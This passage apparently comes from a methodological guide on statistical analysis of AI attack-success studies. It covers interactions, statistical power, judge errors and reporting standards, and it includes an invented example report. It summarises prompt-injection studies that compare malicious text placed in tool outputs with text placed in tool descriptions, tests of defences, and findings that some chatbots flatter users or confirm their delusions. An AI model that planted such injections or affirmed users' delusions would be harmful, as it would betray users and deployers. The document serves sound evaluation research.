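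Leong registered 115 comparisons in the main experiment and then excluded seven because one model, QwQ-32B, had a baseline attack success rate of 0%. Ten of the remaining 108 were significant, compared with 12 of the full 115. In one of the excluded comparisons, successful attacks rose from 0 of 40 runs to 40 of 40 when a defence removed the model's recall tool. This was the only large increase in the experiment, and it did not recur after a restart. Leong reports both the exclusion and the result, whereas reporting only the 108 comparisons would have left out the one case in which a defence seemed to backfire.

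A team can avoid the bias by selecting models with one set of runs and measuring the baseline with a separate set. Leong did this, first screening 18 models with ten runs each. The attack succeeded in all 10 screening runs on QwQ-32B, but in none of 40 runs after Leong reduced the amount of text the model could process. Reusing the screening result as the baseline would have made every defence except removing the recall tool appear to work on that model. Even with a separate baseline, conclusions from models selected this way apply only to models on which the attack already works.

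## Interaction terms and the claims built on them

In the invented evaluation, the defence lowered the ASR by requests from 40% to 26% on model A and from 15% to 12% on model B. A researcher who concludes that the defence works better on model A is claiming an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the defence) depends on the level of another (the model). In percentage points, the interaction is a difference of differences: (40 − 26) − (15 − 12) = 11. It would be zero if the defence lowered both rates by the same number of points.

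Researchers usually estimate interactions with a logistic regression that includes a product term:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂M + β₃DM

Here p is the ASR, D is 1 with the defence on and 0 with it off, and M is 1 for model B and 0 for model A. The product DM is therefore 1 only for model B with the defence on. The defence multiplies model A's odds by e^β₁, here 0.527, and model B's odds by e^(β₁ + β₃), here 0.773. The interaction term is β₃, and e^β₃ is the ratio of the two odds ratios, 0.773/0.527 or 1.47. Researchers test for an interaction on this scale by testing whether β₃ is zero.

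A study with many models, attacks and defences has far more possible interactions than average effects. Researchers often notice an interaction only after seeing the results, and they estimate it less precisely than an average effect.

### Comparing two p-values

The defence's effect was significant on model A (p = 0.004) and not on model B (p = 0.45), but this does not show that the effect differs between the models. Many papers would still report that the defence works on A but not on B. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain this mistake in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. If one study estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10, only the first result is significant. But the difference between the estimates is 15 with a standard error of 14, which chance could easily produce.

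Researchers should test the difference between the two models' changes directly. In the invented evaluation, that difference is 11 points. If the changes are uncorrelated across requests, its standard error is √(4.5² + 2.6²), or 5.2 points, and p is 0.03. The data support an interaction in percentage points, but readers could not have inferred this from the separate p-values, 0.004 and 0.45.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and vulnerable users, compared two effects by their p-values. A language model played users in distress, with or without a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot was conscious. A judge model scored the replies for confirming delusions, enabling harm and directing the user to help. The researchers then tested whether four open models became safer when they assessed whether the user was delusional before each reply,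 and when they also wrote themselves guidance on how to respond.

They report that "Only delusion-aware conditioning paired with guidance reduces delusion confirmation". The evidence is a set of interactions between each condition and the delusional context:

| Condition | Interaction odds ratio, main judge | Interaction odds ratio, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Assess delusion and write guidance | 0.40 (p = 0.011) | 0.26 (p < 0.001) |
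| Assess delusion only | 0.68 (p = 0.29) | 0.55 (p = 0.005) |

With the main judge, the word "only" depends on one p-value being below 0.05 and the other above it. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.36 for each log odds ratio. Both estimates use the same baseline conversations, so they are positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.14. With the second judge, assessment alone also had a significant interaction. The combination's interaction was still stronger, and the difference is probably significant. That is a reason to add the guidance, but it does not support the word "only".

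These odds ratios also don't directly support the sentence based on them, because an interaction measures how much a condition's effect differs between the two contexts, and the sentence is about its effect in delusional conversations. To get that effect, the interaction has to be multiplied by the effect in conversations without delusions. In another of the study's results, asking the chatbot to assess the user's distress multiplied the odds of a worse harm score by 0.36 in conversations without delusions, and the interaction was 2.69 (p = 0.027). In delusional conversations it therefore multiplied the odds by 0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97, which is almost no effect. Aquilina and colleagues correctly conclude that the benefit disappears there, but with seven conditions and three outcomes there were 21 such interactions, so a p-value of 0.027 is weak evidence for any one of them.

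### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a defence halves the ASR of two models, from 40% to 20% on one and from 2% to 1% on the other. Whether there is an interaction depends on how researchers compare the rates:

| Measure | 40% to 20% | 2% to 1% | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 20 points | 1 point | 19 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Odds ratio | 0.375 | 0.495 | Ratio of 1.32 |

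All three rows correctly describe the same four rates, but the choice of scale can also affect whether a result is significant. In the invented evaluation, the interaction was significant in percentage points (p = 0.03) but not in odds, where the ratio of 1.47 has a 95% interval from 0.80 to 2.68 (p = 0.21). A team that looks at both scales before choosing one has an extra chance of getting a significant result.

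Loftus (1978) raised this problem for psychology in *On Interpretation of Interactions*. A measured score may not rise evenly with the quantity researchers care about, and near the bottom of the scale a large change in that quantity may barely move the score. A floor can therefore create an interaction. In the table, for example, the second model's ASR could not have fallen by 20 points because it started below 20%.

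Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models tasks in four settings and placed the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. For Llama-3.3-70B, the ASR by attempts on banking tasks was 43.8% through outputs and 10.4% through descriptions, a gap of 33 points. On office tasks it was 6.2% and 0%, a gap of 6 points. The location of the text therefore mattered about five times as much for banking when measured in points, but more for office tasks when measured as a ratio, because no attack through descriptions succeeded on those tasks.

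Judge errors can create an interaction even on the risk-ratio scale, the one scale where there was none. Suppose the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. The fall from 40% to 20% then appears as 37.2% to 19.6%, a risk ratio of 0.53, while the fall from 2% to 1% appears as 3.8% to 2.9%, a risk ratio of 0.77. A reader would conclude that the defence works less well on the more robust model, but the difference between the ratios comes entirely from false positives.

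The product term in a logistic regression measures an interaction in log odds, so the choice of scale still matters. In *Interaction Terms in Logit and Probit Models*, Ai and Norton (2003) reviewed 72 economics articles that used such terms in nonlinear models and found that none had interpreted the coefficient correctly. If the product term's coefficient, β₃, is exactly zero and the defence multiplies both models' odds by 0.375, their attack success rates fall from 40% to 20% and from 2% to 0.8%, so the reductions still differ by about 19 percentage points. Which model benefits more can also depend on the scale. A fall from 50% to 30% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 10% to 4%, but it is a smaller proportional reduction in odds (the odds are multiplied by 0.43 rather than 0.375).

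Some interactions exist on every scale. If an attack succeeds more often through tool descriptions on one model and less often on another, the risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio all show opposite effects, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can make those effects equal. The same is true if model A is safer under one condition and model B is safer under the other. If neither reversal occurs and both effects are in the same direction, some such rescaling will always remove an interaction between four rates.

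When there is no reversal, researchers should choose the scale that fits their question before they see the data. A developer who wants to know how many harmful answers a defence will prevent needs the difference in percentage points. Someone who wants to know whether the defence stops the same share of otherwise successful attacks on each model needs the risk ratio. The odds ratio is convenient for modelling but seldom answers either question.

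### Why interactions need so much data

Suppose a team splits N independent requests equally among four groups (two models, each with and without a defence), and each outcome has variance σ². To estimate the defence's average effect, the team subtracts the average outcome of the N/2 requests without the defence from that of the N/2 requests with it. The variance of this difference is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2), or 4σ²/N. To estimate the interaction, the team adds and subtracts four averages of N/4 requests each, so the variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4), or 16σ²/N, and the standard error is twice that of the average effect.

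Because the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, detecting an interaction takes four times as many requests as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large, it takes 16 times as many. Gelman made the figure of 16 well known in a 2018 post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction than to estimate a main effect*. An interaction half the size of the average effect is not unusually small. For example, a defence that lowers the ASR by 12.5 points on one model and 7.5 points on another has an average effect of 10 points and an interaction of 5 points.

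A study with 80% power to detect an average effect has 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size and 11% power to detect one half that size. For the smaller interaction, an estimate has to be at least 2.8 times the true value to be significant, and about 4% of significant estimates have the wrong sign.

These ratios apply directly to attack success rates of moderate size. Suppose a defence lowers the ASR from 40% to 20% on one model and from 40% to 30% on another. With separate requests in each group, detecting the 10-point interaction with 80% power takes about 670 requests per group, compared with about 75 for the average reduction of 15 points. Near zero, the required numbers become prohibitive. If both models start at 2%, showing that a defence cuts the ASR by half on one and only a quarter on the other takes around 12,500 independent attempts in each of the four groups.

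Sakib and colleagues also tested defences, using three models on banking tasks:

| Defence | ASR through tool outputs | ASR through tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% |
| Marking untrusted text ("spotlighting") | 17.4% | 53.9% |
| Filtering the available tools | 0% | 0% |

Repeating the user's request seems to help against text in outputs but not against text in descriptions, and the two effects differ by 11.2 percentage points. The reported percentages fit about 140 attempts per cell. If all attempts were independent, both within and between cells, the standard error would be 7.2 points, the p-value 0.12 and the minimum detectable interaction about 20 points. However, the researchers used the same tasks in every cell, and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes with and without the defence would lower the p-value to about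 0.03. Attempts that share an attacker's goal also resemble each other, which raises the p-value again. A paired analysis that allowed for this clustering could settle whether the defence's effect depends on where the text appears.

The introduction says that repeating the instruction and spotlighting "substantially reduce attack success on tool outputs", which clearly goes further than the table supports. Spotlighting lowered it by 0.7 points, or one success in 144 attempts. The introduction adds that both leave "much higher residual vulnerability" through descriptions, which is true, but the undefended rate was already nearly three times as high there. The clearest result in the table is that filtering stopped every attack through either route. Even this result shows an interaction when measured in points (a drop of 18 through outputs against 51 through descriptions), solely because the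 starting rates differed. Filtering also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

### From an overall test to one striking pair

An overall interaction test checks whether effects differ anywhere in a design. With the six models and four configurations in Gringras's scaffolding study, the test has (6 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 15 degrees of freedom, one for each independent way the models could respond differently to the configurations. A significant result is evidence that at least one of these differences is real, but it does not show which one or how large it is.

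Readers are likely to remember a much more specific comparison, from the sycophancy benchmark. The map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a gap of 35.6 points. Gringras highlights this pair because the gap is so large, but the largest of many noisy gaps usually overstates the true difference, and even a very small overall p-value doesn't correct for that.

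A separate check shows that the 35.6-point sycophancy gap is not a product of searching through many comparisons. Sycophancy results were available for five models and the other three benchmarks had six, which gives 55 pairs of models per scaffold and 165 in total. Each model answered about 500 sycophancy questions per configuration, so the standard error of the gap would be at most 4.5 points even if the shared questions added no precision. After a Bonferroni correction for all 165 pairs, a gap would need to exceed about 16 points to be significant. The observed gap is more than twice that, with a corrected interval from about 19 to 52 points, though the true gap may be well below 35.6.

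The opposite signs matter more than the size of the interaction. Each change is more than five standard errors from zero, so both directions are secure. The reversal holds on every scale, and a floor effect can't explain it. A single reliable reversal also disproves any general claim that the scaffold makes models more sycophantic or less so, which is why Gringras can say that the result is "enough to rule out blanket statements" about scaffolding.

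The reversal could occur even if the scaffold affects both models through the same mechanism. Without the scaffold, the models' shares of non-sycophantic answers ranged from 11% to 49%. A scaffold that made all models' answers more alike would raise the low shares and lower the high ones. Checking this explanation requires comparing each model's starting rate with its change.

Gringras goes too far in stating that "Only by testing per-configuration can we obtain useful measurements of safety". With the ReAct scaffold, every model's average over the benchmarks changed by less than 3 points, so scores from direct calls were a useful guide to those averages. The evidence supports a narrower recommendation to test configurations that alter the model's input, as map-reduce does.

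### A likelihood ratio of 1,036 and what it covers

Sakib and colleagues tested whether the effect of moving the malicious text differs between models. They fitted a logistic regression to 6,830 attempts, with and without an interaction between model and location. Adding the interaction's 12 terms improved the fit (likelihood-ratio statistic 1036.4, p ≈ 10^−214). They call this "overwhelming evidence that models respond differently to the two injection surfaces".

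The regression treats the attempts as independent after adjusting for the average difficulty of each attacker's goal. But the 6,830 attempts form 3,415 matched pairs, and the sample sizes suggest that they involve only about 35 goals, each combined with five or more user tasks. The researchers found that models differ greatly in which goals they carry out, and that this variation is larger than the interaction they were testing. A model that carries out a goal in one task is likely to carry it out in another, so the attempts contain less information than 6,830 independent attempts would.

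If all attempts with the same model, goal and location had identical outcomes, the design effect would be about 10. Dividing the statistic by 10 leaves roughly 100, for which the p-value is still below 10^−14. The result would lose significance only if the design effect reached about 49. The figure of 10^−214 is meaningless as a probability, but these 13 models almost certainly do respond differently on these tasks, so "overwhelming" is a fair description here.

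The directions of the effects also support this. Averaged over the four settings, Gemini-3-Flash had an ASR of 8.8% through tool outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while GPT-4.1 had 54.9% through tool outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. Each model's effect had the same sign in all four settings.

The evidence is weaker for other models, tasks and wording. All the main experiments used one template for the malicious text, and Sakib and colleagues say that other templates remain to be tested. They also estimate that testing only tool outputs understates a model's higher ASR by 9.1 points on average. The interval runs from 4.4 to 14.3 when they resample the paired results, but from 1.6 to 21.1 when they resample whole models, which is the relevant interval for claims about models in general. Leaving out Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 lowers the average to 2.1 points.

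In a small replication, the researchers built four scenarios outside the original benchmark and ran four models on them, five times per scenario for each location. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 were again weaker at the same location as in the main study. Llama-3.3-70B reversed, with an ASR of 25% through outputs and 75% through descriptions, compared with averages of about 32% and 5% in the main study. The paper correctly cites the replication as evidence that models differ in which location is weaker, but it does not comment on this reversal. Each rate comes from 20 runs of only four scenarios, so the reversal may be due to the choice of scenarios. It is still a reason not to assume that a model's weaker location will stay the same on new tasks.

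Claims about kinds of model are more limited still, because their sample size is the number of models tested. Aquilina and colleagues found that two proprietary models almost never confirmed delusions, while four open models often did. Thousands of conversations make the differences between these six models very clear, but a test that shuffled the label "proprietary" among them could not produce a p-value below 1/15, or 0.067. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the gap is "consistent with" differences in training data, and six models could not support a much stronger claim.

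### Variance shares and reversals that noise can produce

Some papers measure an interaction by its share of the variation in results. They arrange the success rates in a grid, with models in the rows and attacks in the columns, calculate how much of the variation the row and column averages explain, and count the rest as interaction. But the rest also includes sampling error. If each cell has ten requests and a true ASR of 30%, its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the grid will appear to contain an interaction even if every attack affects every model in the same way.

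Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared published grids with simulated data that contained no interaction. They fitted a model in which attacks and models have separate, additive effects on the log odds, generated new results with the same number of attempts in each cell, and calculated the interaction's share again:

| Benchmark | Observed share | Share without any interaction (90% range) |
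|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.5% | 5.8% to 7.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | 20.3% | 16.2% to 17.6% |

The observed shares are nearly equal, but the simulation accounts for about a third of the HarmBench figure and 84% of the SORRY-Bench figure, which Bhatti and Vaddina describe as widely quoted. Because the simulated effects are additive in log odds, the comparison also removes any interaction that appears only because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. The observed SORRY-Bench share lies outside the simulated range, so some interaction remains, but it is about 3% of the variation, not 20%.

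A high count of reversed rankings is also not evidence of an interaction until researchers know what count to expect without one. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated models that were all equally vulnerable to each of 16 attacks, and sampling error alone reversed the order of 99.2% of pairs on at least one attack. In the real data, only 43.8% of pairs reversed, even though the variance comparison on HarmBench found an interaction between models and attacks. Real models differ in overall robustness, which keeps many pairs in order.

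Sakib and colleagues report such a count as their headline result. When they moved the malicious text from outputs to descriptions, 35 of 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order. Their interval of 39.7% to 52.6% reflects how much the count varies under resampling. It doesn't show how many reversals would occur if location had the same effect on every model. Some reversals also involve near ties. For example, Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B count as a reversal, although both had an ASR of about 32% when the text was in outputs.

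The published rates also show that 19 of the 35 reversals in model order involve Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-4.1. Among the other 11 models, 16 of 55 pairs (29%) changed order. The researchers tested eight models on 175 pairs of tasks and five on 403, so the rankings partly compare performance on different tasks. None of this affects the large, consistent reversals within single models, which are better evidence than the number of model pairs that changed order.

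### Interactions under a different judge

A judge that makes different mistakes in different conditions can create or hide an interaction, so repeating the analysis with another judge is worthwhile. Aquilina and colleagues did this for their whole study. One question was whether assessing delusions and writing guidance produced a larger increase in how often chatbots directed users to help during delusional conversations than during others. The interaction odds ratio was 1.65 with the main judge, which was not significant (p = 0.098), and 2.30 with the second judge, which was significant (p = 0.001).

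The judges do not clearly contradict each other. The 95% intervals implied by their results, about 0.9 to 3.0 and 1.4 to 3.8, overlap widely, and the estimates point the same way. Concluding that the judges disagree would repeat the mistake of comparing two p-values. The researchers treat the second result as strengthening their conclusion, which is reasonable as long as readers also see the first.

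Another interaction was significant with both judges but differed much more in size. As simulated users moved from mild distress to a risk of harm, delusional framing became less favourable to a safety intervention. The odds ratio for this change was 0.39 with the main judge (p < 0.001) and 0.72 with the second (p = 0.037). With the main judge, the odds ratio for delusional framing was 1.62 at mild distress and 1.62 × 0.39, or 0.63, at the most dangerous stage, so the framing went from raising the odds of an intervention to lowering them. If the second judge's odds ratio had also started at 1.62, an interaction of 0.72 would have reduced it only to 1.17, and the framing would still have raised the odds. A check that records only whether both results were significant would miss this difference.

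### Looking for dangerous exceptions

Researchers have good reason to report many interactions, because averages can conceal serious failures. In the study of tool outputs and descriptions, the average ASR over all 13 models was 37.5% through outputs and 31.5% through descriptions. But GPT-5.4 had no successful attacks in 403 attempts through outputs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.7% if the attempts are independent, and an average ASR of 29.4% through descriptions. A company using GPT-5.4 that saw only the overall averages might wrongly decide that descriptions are slightly safer. Gringras makes the same point about the pooled estimates in the scaffolding study.

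Researchers should look for such exceptions. An unexpected weakness in one model is a good reason to run more attempts on that model, even at p = 0.2. But a published claim that one model is more vulnerable than others to a certain attack needs a test of the difference.

Often the company does not need to estimate an interaction. To decide whether to deploy GPT-5.4, it needs that model's attack success rate through descriptions, with an interval. The decision does not depend on whether other models have the same weakness, and estimating one rate takes far less data than comparing four.

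The low power of interaction tests is also less of an obstacle to finding the worst exceptions, because the figure of 16 applies to an interaction half as large as the average effect. The difference of differences between Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 is 114 points, which a handful of attempts per group would reveal. Sakib and colleagues used a few paired attempts to choose the weaker surface for each model and setting. One pair recovered 42% of the gain from knowing the weaker surface in advance, five pairs 73% and ten pairs 80%. Developers can therefore screen every configuration they plan to release for large exceptions with a few paired attempts, although a screen that small will miss most exceptions of 5 or 10 points.

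## Reporting standards and a filled-in example

Researchers who notice an interaction like the 11-point one between models A and B will find little guidance in existing standards on how to report it. Nearly all of the standards call for some measure of uncertainty, and a few cover sample size or planning. They contain almost nothing on multiple comparisons or rates near zero.

### Who has written standards, and whom they bind

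The main US proposal is NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released as a draft in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Adoption is voluntary. The draft's introduction, quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), concentrates on capabilities but notes that many of the practices also apply to robustness. Public comment closed on March 31, 2026. NIST has since opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on studies of how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

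Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union built on the NIST draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance document. In July, *Best Practice* still linked to the initial NIST draft. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover studies of attack success rates, but much of its advice still applies to them.

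*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry department, ISED, proposes voluntary practices for evaluations of all kinds, including jailbreak tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, also a voluntary standard, in 2025 for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. These benchmarks test what a model can do, not how well it resists attack.

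The checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has more force. Under the 2025 rules, the organisers reject papers submitted without it. But researchers may still leave out error bars if they answer "no" to the question about them and give a reason, such as the amount of computation needed.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to regulation, because companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The network notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Any of the statistical problems in attack studies could count as a threat to one of these, but the three terms do not specify how many requests to test or which comparisons to correct.

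### What they ask for and what they leave out

Uncertainty gets the most attention in these reporting standards. ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The post does not name a method, but the limits match the Wilson interval. The usual normal approximation would give 76% to 90%. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the NIST draft also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. STREAM asks for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.

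ISED then compares the model that scored 83 with one that scored 87, and suggests that because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second is better. That conclusion is right here. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did, they would differ on only four questions, which gives p = 0.125 in a paired test. But overlap is a poor general rule. In the invented evaluation, model A's Wilson intervals run from 31% to 50% without the defence and from 18% to 35% with it. These overlap, but the paired test gives p = 0.004, so a team that followed the rule would have dismissed its clearest finding.

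A report can also include an interval and still understate the uncertainty, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's did by treating repeated attempts as independent. A standard that only required an interval would not have caught this. The NeurIPS checklist is better because it also calls for researchers to state which sources of variation the error bars capture and how they calculated them. NIST similarly argues, in its companion report on statistical models, that evaluators should adopt an explicit model and disclose its assumptions. It illustrates this with 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. The same kind of statistical model would work less well for an attack study with few successes, since the data would contain little information about how requests differ.

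The network's advice on sample size is to run a power analysis "where possible" and several trials per item, within the evaluator's budget. ISED's post and the NeurIPS checklist give no equivalent advice.

The network's planning advice is stricter about data than about preregistration. In its glossary, the network calls preregistration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before work on the model begins. The definition does not mention a dated public record, so an internal document that the team could later rewrite would satisfy it. In the main text, the network tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results only from another, and it calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

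As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though a footnote adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets matters more. That split would be bad for a set of 100 requests. If 25 requests remain and the attack breaks ten of them, the ASR is still 40%, but the 95% interval runs from 23% to 59%. For the paired test to have 80% power, a defence would have to lower the ASR by about 30 points, even if it never made a request easier to break. A team with 100 requests should probably write new ones for tuning and keep most of the original set for the test.

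Of the documents described here, only the NIST draft and STREAM might give a rule for multiple comparisons. However, the network tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. It presents this as transparency, but readers can also use the record to see how many chances the team had to find a good result.

The most specific advice on low rates is the NeurIPS checklist's warning against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. This warning applies to the usual interval for two successes in 100 attempts, which extends below zero, but not to the interval for no successes, which has zero width. When no attack succeeds, the network's advice to read the transcripts of failed runs is more useful, because they could show that the software never delivered the attack or could not read the answers.

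Developers' reports can leave similar gaps even when they give exact counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 counted failures only by prompt, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response. ISED's proposal would address this by requiring evaluators to say whether a result covers a single trial or repeated attempts by a user who asks in hundreds of different ways.

### Secrecy and small budgets

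Publishing an attack helps other researchers check a study, but it also helps criminals repeat the attack. ISED proposes maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, details of attacks, and test questions that could end up in training data. Under its proposal, the public would get results and a general description, trusted bodies such as governments could get more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full findings to fix the model.

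Evaluators can publish almost all of the statistical information, because the number of requests, the attempts allowed, the judge's error rates, the planned tests and the counts reveal nothing about how an attack works. ISED wants evaluators to publish the judge's instructions, but a scoring guide for answers about weapons may contain dangerous details.

A plan that describes the attack can also stay private. The team can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text) and show the plan to trusted reviewers. This proves that the plan existed in that form when the team published the hash. It doesn't prove that the team had no other plans, so a reviewer should ask how many hashes the team published.

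The most useful thing to publish is probably a table with one row per request and, for each condition, the number of successful attempts. For 100 requests and four conditions, that is 400 numbers, which the team already has. Readers can use the table to pair the conditions by request, account for repeated attempts and calculate both kinds of ASR. Beyer and colleagues lacked such a table when they compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team can shuffle the rows and leave out the text of the requests so nobody can look up which ones worked.

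Small teams can fairly object to the remaining standards, because preregistration, human checks of the judge and a power simulation all take time. The network acknowledges that it is an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. If money for model responses is the constraint, testing more requests is usually better than repeating each one more often. With 400 responses, a team can test 100 requests once in each of four conditions, or ten requests ten times in each. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the share of breakable requests is 3% for the first option and 26% for the second. However, the first bound applies to success in one attempt and the second to success in ten, so a team that needs to know about persistent attackers can't save money by testing each request only once.

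The easiest way to reduce the work is to claim less. A team that wants to know only whether the defence helps on model A can leave out model B, which halves the number of responses and removes the need for a correction for multiple comparisons. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting formats could encourage gaming, and a long form would tempt people to fill in boxes without thinking. The overview of Gringras's paper labels Phase 2 "pre-registered" even though its sample broke the plan, so a report needs a list of deviations as well as a completed box.

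### An example report

Everything in this example is invented. It adds some details to the evaluation of 100 requests, two models and one defence. The team wrote the report before collecting data and left blanks for the numbers, as the network's definition of preregistration suggests.

The team registered this plan publicly before the first attempt:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The defence lowers the ASR on model A, on model B or on both |
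| Outcome | Share of requests broken at least once in ten attempts |
| Requests | 100, drawn at random from a pool of 600; the team used none of them to develop the attack or the defence |
| Attack | One attack with fixed settings; every attempt starts afresh |
| Judge | A language model with fixed instructions; people read every response it flags and a random 300 that it does not |
| Missing responses | Repeat once; report any that are still missing as inconclusive |
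| Tests | Exact paired test for each model, two-sided |
| Family | Both tests, with Holm's correction at 0.05 |
| Minimum detectable effect (80% power) | A fall of 9 points if no request breaks only with the defence on; about 15 points if 4% of requests do |
| Exploratory | Everything else, including categories of request and differences between the models |

The two tests form one family because a significant result on either model would let the team announce that the defence works. The minimum detectable effects use a threshold of 0.025, the stricter of the two in Holm's procedure. If model B's baseline turns out to be 15%, the defence would have to prevent 60% of the breaks before the team could expect to detect it, even with the more favourable minimum detectable effect of 9 points.

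The judge flagged 402 of the 4,000 responses, and people rejected 12 of these as false positives. No responses were missing. The results were:

| Model | Defence | Requests broken, of 100 | 95% interval (Wilson) | Successful attempts, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | 40 | 31% to 50% | 120 |
| A | on | 26 | 18% to 35% | 60 |
| B | off | 15 | 9% to 23% | 120 |
| B | on | 12 | 7% to 20% | 90 |

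The last column has no intervals, but the team publishes the successes for each request, so readers can calculate them with an allowance for clustering. The two planned comparisons were:

| Model | Broken only with defence off | Broken only with defence on | Fall in ASR (95% interval) | p | p after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 4 | 14 points (5 to 23) | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 points (−2 to 8) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

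The report also has one floored cell. On model B, the attack succeeded on none of the 20 requests about weapons, with or without the defence. On model A, it succeeded on six of them without the defence, so the attack and the judge can both work on requests of this kind.

Each result supports one sentence and falls short of a stronger one that a press release might prefer:

| Result | Sentence the data permit | Sentence they do not permit |
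|---|---|---|
| Defence on model A | "On requests like these, the defence lowered the share that this attack broke within ten attempts by 14 points (5 to 23)." | "The defence protects model A from jailbreaks." |
| Defence on model B | "We could not determine whether the defence helps on model B. The data are compatible with anything from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 8." | "The defence does not work on model B." |
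| Weapons requests on model B | "The attack broke none of 20 requests. Without the defence, the 95% upper bound on the share it would break is 14%." | "With the defence, model B is safe against weapons requests." |
| Difference between the models (exploratory) | "The defence may prevent more breaks on model A than on model B. We did not plan this comparison, and it needs a test on new requests." | "The defence works on model A but not on model B." |
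| Check of the judge | "People found no missed successes in 300 unflagged responses." | "The judge misses nothing." |

The stronger claim about model A does not hold because the attack still succeeded on 26 requests with the defence on, and because the team tested only one attack.

The sentence about weapons requests would also mislead readers, by implying that the defence caused a result that model B also achieved without it. In addition, 20 requests are too few to call either condition safe. The team could not fix this by pooling the two sets of results to make 40, because both sets come from the same 20 requests.

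The check of the judge leaves room for errors that could change the comparison between conditions. If the 300 responses are independent, the upper bound on the share of missed successes is 1%, or about 36 of the 3,598 unflagged responses. In the worst case, each of the 36 would turn an unbroken request into a broken one in some condition. Reading the 702 responses takes about 12 hours at one minute each. A team that has time to read more should concentrate on requests that count as unbroken, since another success on a broken request does not change the primary outcome.

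The team will most want to publish the difference between the models. The report should give it as 11 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 21, and add that it was significant in percentage points but not in odds. It should also give the number of new requests that a planned test in percentage points would need for 80% power. If requests vary as they did here, that number is about 175 for a true difference of 11 points and about 700 for a difference half as large, which is quite possible for a result that the team noticed only afterwards.
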